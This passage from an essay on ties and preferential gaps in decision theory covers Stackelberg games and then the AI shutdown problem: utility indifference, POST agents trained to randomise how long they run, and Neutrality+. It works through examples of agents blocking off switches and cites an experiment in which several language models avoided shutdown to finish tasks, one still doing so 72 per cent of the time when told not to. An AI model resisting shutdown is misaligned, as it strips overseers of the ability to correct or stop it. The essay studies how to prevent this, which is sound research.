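| 66% | 3.4 | 3.3 | 1.36 |
| Two thirds | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 if he tries the bank, 13.3 if he tries the museum |
| 70% | 3 | 3.5 | 14 |

The owner does best by scheduling the guard at the bank on two thirds of nights, which makes the thief indifferent, provided that he then goes to the bank. If she can't rely on this, she can schedule the guard there slightly less often and lose almost nothing. But then no schedule is best, because she can always do better by moving a little closer to two thirds, and at two thirds itself she risks losing 13.3. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) reports a similar result for the games it studies, which always have an equilibrium if ties are assumed to break in the leader's favour but may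 have none if they are assumed to break against the leader.

Game theorists often justify the favourable assumption by pointing to small adjustments like this one. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) goes too far in claiming that the leader can always make the follower strictly prefer the response she wants by changing her strategy very slightly. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) credits Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir with a more careful version, which holds for *generic* games, roughly those whose payoffs contain no special coincidences. The principal's game without a bonus isn't generic, because nothing she does can affect the agent's two payoffs of 3. Such equal payoffs may be a rare coincidence among thieves, but designers who make an agent indifferent create them on purpose.

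The leader must make a larger adjustment for noisy followers. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) considers followers who may take any response whose value is within some margin of the best. If the thief's margin is 1, the guard must spend slightly less than 60 per cent of nights at the bank to keep him away from the museum, and the owner loses about 1.6 instead of 1.33. The paper also defines an *inducibility gap*, the largest margin by which the leader can make any given response the follower's best. The gap is 5 in the thief's game, because the guard can make the museum worth at most 5 more to the thief than the bank, by always being at the bank, and can make the bank worth up to 10 more than the museum, by always being at the museum. The gap is zero in the principal's game without a bonus.

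### Making shutdown worth as much as staying on

Researchers may want to create ties deliberately to keep agents from resisting shutdown. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, so it may try to stop anyone from switching it off. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trace one solution to Stuart Armstrong's 2010 proposal of *utility indifference*, which adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that shutting down always has the same expected utility as staying on.

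Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0. Someone has an even chance of pressing the off switch, and the agent can block the switch, which subtracts 1 from the value it gets. Leaving the switch alone is worth 5 on average and blocking it is worth 9, so the agent blocks it. If the correcting term adds 10 to the value of shutting down, leaving the switch alone is worth 10 and blocking it is still 9, so the agent leaves it alone. If staying on becomes worth 12, the correcting term has to rise to 12 as well.

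This creates a tie between staying on and shutting down, so even a tiny difference can break it. If blocking the switch takes no effort, both acts are worth 10 and the tie-breaking rule determines which one the agent takes. If the switch is in the agent's way and blocking it saves 0.01 of effort, an exact maximiser will block it every time. If the correction is 9.8 instead of 10, leaving the switch alone is worth only 9.9, so the agent will block it whenever doing so takes less than 0.1 of effort.

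In 2015, Nate Soares, Armstrong and two colleagues set out four conditions for a *corrigible* agent, one that accepts correction. As Thorstad (2026) lists them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the agent should tolerate or assist attempts to change it or turn it off, not deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as the system evolves. An agent that is merely indifferent to shutdown has no reason to repair a broken off switch, so it can meet the first condition without meeting the third.

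### Agents that randomise over how long they run

A more recent proposal replaces the tie with a preferential gap. Its central condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A POST agent that collects coins prefers a short run with two coins to a short run with one, and a long run with four to a long run with three. But it has no preference between any short run and any long one. No number of extra coins makes it prefer the long run, whereas a large enough bonus would close the gap between law and teaching.

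Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. By this definition, the shopper who always takes the can on the left prefers that can. "Preference" is an odd word for her habit, but the definition suits designers who mostly need to know what an agent will do.

To produce this behaviour, Thornley and colleagues train the agent over a series of rounds in the same small grid. In each round it can collect coins and can enter a cell containing a button that delays shutdown. The reward for each coin is:

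reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *c* is the value of the coin, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen. Dividing by *m* makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one before any discount, even if the long one contains far more coins. The discount depends on *a*, the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, so an agent that keeps choosing the same length earns less and less. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *i* is the number of the current round, and *k* is the number of lengths available.

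The agent must also be unable to remember which lengths it chose before. Suppose there are 32 rounds, two possible lengths and a λ of 0.9, and the agent always collects as much as it can:

| Policy | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Always a long run | 15.9 |
| A fair coin decides the length each time | 32.7 |
| 16 long runs, then 16 short ones | 36.9 |

An agent with a memory could follow the fixed schedule in the last row instead of randomising. Without a memory, it can vary its runs only at random, like the forgetful person looking for her keys.

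Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that, if there is more than one round, any policy that maximises expected reward chooses between lengths as randomly as possible. The theorem appears to be too general. Their own experiments used series of 64 rounds and a λ of 0.9. With those settings, the formula gives an average reward of 66.9 to an agent that tosses a fair coin, but 67.6 to one that chooses the same length 70 per cent of the time. In a series this long, the large rewards for choosing a neglected length start to favour an uneven split. The difference in reward is only about 1 per cent, and they report that their agents did learn to randomise. In series of 32 rounds, which later experiments used, a fair coin earns more than a 70 per cent split.

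In those experiments, reported in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to situations the agent hasn't met. They trained agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. They also turned the task into written questions for a language model, with five possible courses of action. In one question, the model could collect a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or press it and collect a coin worth 4. An ideal POST agent would choose each of these half the time and never choose the other three options, such as pressing the button and then collecting nothing.

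Cullen and colleagues measure *neutrality* by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, this works like the randomness index for language models, so a 77–23 split scores about 0.78 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. *Usefulness* is the share of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collects. The two kinds of agent trained on grids scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness. The language model scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness.

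The grid agents were also 11 and 18 per cent more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomising kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

### From random lengths to leaving the switch alone

Thornley and colleagues address the worry that an agent that tosses a coin over whether to delay its own shutdown is unsafe. They answer that agents in the wider world almost always choose between acts that make various lengths more or less likely, rather than choosing a definite length, and that a POST agent should behave differently in those cases. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) argues that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a principle called Neutrality+. An agent that follows it adds up how well an act would turn out for each possible length and ignores how likely the act makes each length.

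Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of being shut down early if it leaves its off switch alone, but can spend 1 to block the switch and reduce that chance to 1 per cent.

| Act | Value if the run is short | Value if it is long | Expected utility | Sum used by Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Block the switch | 3 | 9 | 8.94 | 12 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the switch, while an agent that follows Neutrality+ always leaves it alone. The Neutrality+ agent can still plan for a long run. If it could give up 1 in a short run to gain 5 in a long one, the sum would rise from 14 to 18, so it would make the investment.

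The principle depends on resistance lowering the agent's score. If blocking the switch took no time or effort, both acts would score 14 and Neutrality+ wouldn't rank either above the other. If blocking it helped with the task, the agent would block it. In practice, resisting shutdown will usually take some time or effort, but an agent might disable a switch just because it is in the way.

A later online post, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports a more direct test. Language models trained to randomise over lengths faced new situations in which they could give something up to influence when they were shut down. The training cut their average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of questions on which influencing shutdown was the model's most likely answer fell from 59 to 1 per cent for Qwen and from 53 to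 0 per cent for Llama.

These are large improvements, but an agent that follows Neutrality+ would never pay, and Qwen would still pay 30 per cent of the time if its answers were drawn at random from its probabilities. Always taking its most likely answer would almost eliminate these payments, but Qwen would then give the same answer to the same question every time, so it would no longer randomise over lengths.

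A POST agent needs to choose some acts with probability near a half and others with probability near zero. Softmax choice over learned values gives every act a noticeable chance, as it did with act C in the first table, so Thornley and colleagues rejected it and used a training method that adjusts the probabilities directly.

### What neutrality gives up

Thorstad's main objection is that a neutral agent leaves a lot of useful work undone. In one example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. The agent can collect one coin in the shorter run and both coins on the grid in the longer one. If each coin is worth 1, an ordinary agent presses the button and gets 2, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer run offered 100, the neutral agent would average 50.5, compared with 100 for the ordinary agent, and still have a perfect usefulness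 score.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail. He does keep more money in either case, but he ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does as well as it can for each length but ignores its influence over the length.

Cullen and colleagues anticipated this. They say that the total number of coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but that an agent that maximised it would always choose the longer run, and agents with that preference may resist shutdown. Neutrality+ also limits the loss of usefulness, since the agent will still invest in a long run that it hasn't tried to bring about.

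Some loss remains outside shutdown cases, though. In the table above, suppose the agent is a delivery robot, and the 1 is what it must give up to detour around a bridge that may collapse and end its run early. The numbers are the same, so the robot takes the bridge. Its designers could treat accidents differently from shutdowns, but then the robot would need to tell the two apart reliably.

Thorstad also doubts that agents need to be built to be indifferent. The theorems that predict agents will resist shutdown mostly describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has found in the street but drops it when told to. A request to shut down may also give the agent evidence that carrying on would do harm.

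As evidence, Thorstad cites an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues with 13 language models. Three avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials to finish a set of maths problems. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0 and 2 per cent in two of the three, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Thorstad thinks this is mostly a problem with one model, and notes that nothing serious was at stake. But if a plain instruction can fail this often in even one leading model, designers have some reason to look for a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

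Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose giving shutdown instructions *lexical priority*, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying one. The value of the task then only breaks ties between acts that obey equally well. This avoids making the agent indifferent to how long it runs, but near-ties may become a problem. If the agent ranks acts by how likely they are to satisfy the instruction, it will sacrifice the whole task to raise that likelihood by one in a million.

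### Agents that can't tell a tie from a gap

Benavoli and colleagues also show how a person's preferential gaps can mislead an agent that learns from her. If she has to choose between two options she can't compare, she may pick one today and the other next week. An agent that assumes she always has a definite preference will conclude that she makes mistakes. If it is also overconfident about what she wants, it has less reason to let her overrule it.

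An agent that ranks its options by one weighted score can't represent a gap. Wang calls this the *Identification Problem*. One of Wang's examples is a self-driving car that scores each possible path by combining safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios, and nobody claims the weights express a considered moral judgement.

Some systems keep the objectives separate and list every option that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. This doesn't solve the problem, because the list can include ties, gaps and options that anyone would rank without hesitation, such as Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Measuring the entropy of an agent's choices doesn't solve it either, since an even split may come from uncertainty, a tie or a gap.

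Wang's point about entropy also applies to the neutrality score. A score of 1 shows that an agent randomises evenly between short and long runs, but not that it has a gap. It would be better evidence of a gap if the agent kept randomising evenly when the long run yielded more coins. An agent that passed this test would be a partial exception to Wang's claim, since training to maximise a single reward would have produced behaviour that fits a gap. But the agent still wouldn't have identified a hard choice in a way that let it warn anybody.

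As a possible solution, Wang suggests an *ensemble*, a set of reward functions that give the objectives slightly different weights. Each function corresponds to one permissible ranking in Hájek and Rabinowicz's model, so the agent treats a choice as hard when the functions disagree. For example, suppose a car has to swerve. Swerving left carries a risk of 2 for its passenger and 4 for a cyclist, and swerving right reverses these numbers. If one reward function multiplies the passenger's risk by 1.5 and the other multiplies the cyclist's risk by 1.5, the first favors swerving left and the second favors swerving right, so the agent treats the choice as hard.

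| Manoeuvre | Total risk, passenger weighted more | Total risk, cyclist weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | 7 | 8 |
| Swerve right | 8 | 7 |
| Swerve right, passenger's risk reduced by 0.1 | 7.85 | 6.9 |

The two functions rank left and right differently, and still do after the small improvement, so the car would report a gap. If it could brake instead, with a risk of 1 to each person, both functions would rank braking first.

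Wang has developed this idea but hasn't tested it. Someone also has to decide which weights to include, and a wide enough range would make almost every choice look hard. An epistemicist could use the same ensemble, with identical calculations, and say that one of its functions is correct but nobody knows which.

### What a deadline leaves open

An agent that recognised a gap would still have to respond to it. Wang says it could defer to a human, pick arbitrarily, or revise its objectives until it prefers one option. Wang calls this last response *resolving* a hard choice, and thinks no known technology lets AI agents do it the way people do. Some systems adjust their own reward functions, but within limits and for purposes that their designers set. Wang also gives reasons not to build agents that could resolve hard choices. Their objectives might drift away from ours, their decisions would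 be harder to explain, and we may want to reserve some judgements about values for people.

A short deadline often rules out deferring as well. Wang argues that a car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would be dangerous and would defeat the purpose of automating the driving. The same is probably true of automated trading and some medical and military systems. Even the ensemble may take too long, because it calculates many scores instead of one. An agent with only a second or two can usually only pick, or use a single set of weights that hides the gap.

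People can still make some of these decisions in advance. A hospital could set a rule this month for how its software should treat two patients with competing claims to a liver, and the software could apply it in seconds when a liver arrives. When the deadline is a few hours away, an agent can ask someone and wait, but it needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. If the rule is to take the first option listed, whoever decides the order of the list may be making the decision without knowing it.

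Wang grants that picking at random is fast, takes few resources and may be fairer, but thinks it may weaken accountability. Randomising cuts the causal link between an agent's internal states and what it does, which partly releases it from responsibility. Wang concludes that if we want to hold an AI agent accountable for a hard choice, it must be able to resolve that choice and actually do so. Wang calls that condition a big "if" because most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all.

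Most programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number, or seed, so an investigator who has the seed can often reproduce the agent's selection. But the seed has nothing to do with the agent's objectives, so it can't explain the selection in terms of anything the agent values.

The company that built the agent, however, can be questioned about its design. If a car picks at random between swerving left and right, then goes right and injures the cyclist, the company may be unable to tell him why it went that way. But it can still be asked why swerving right was an option, why the car couldn't brake, and who decided to leave the rest to chance.
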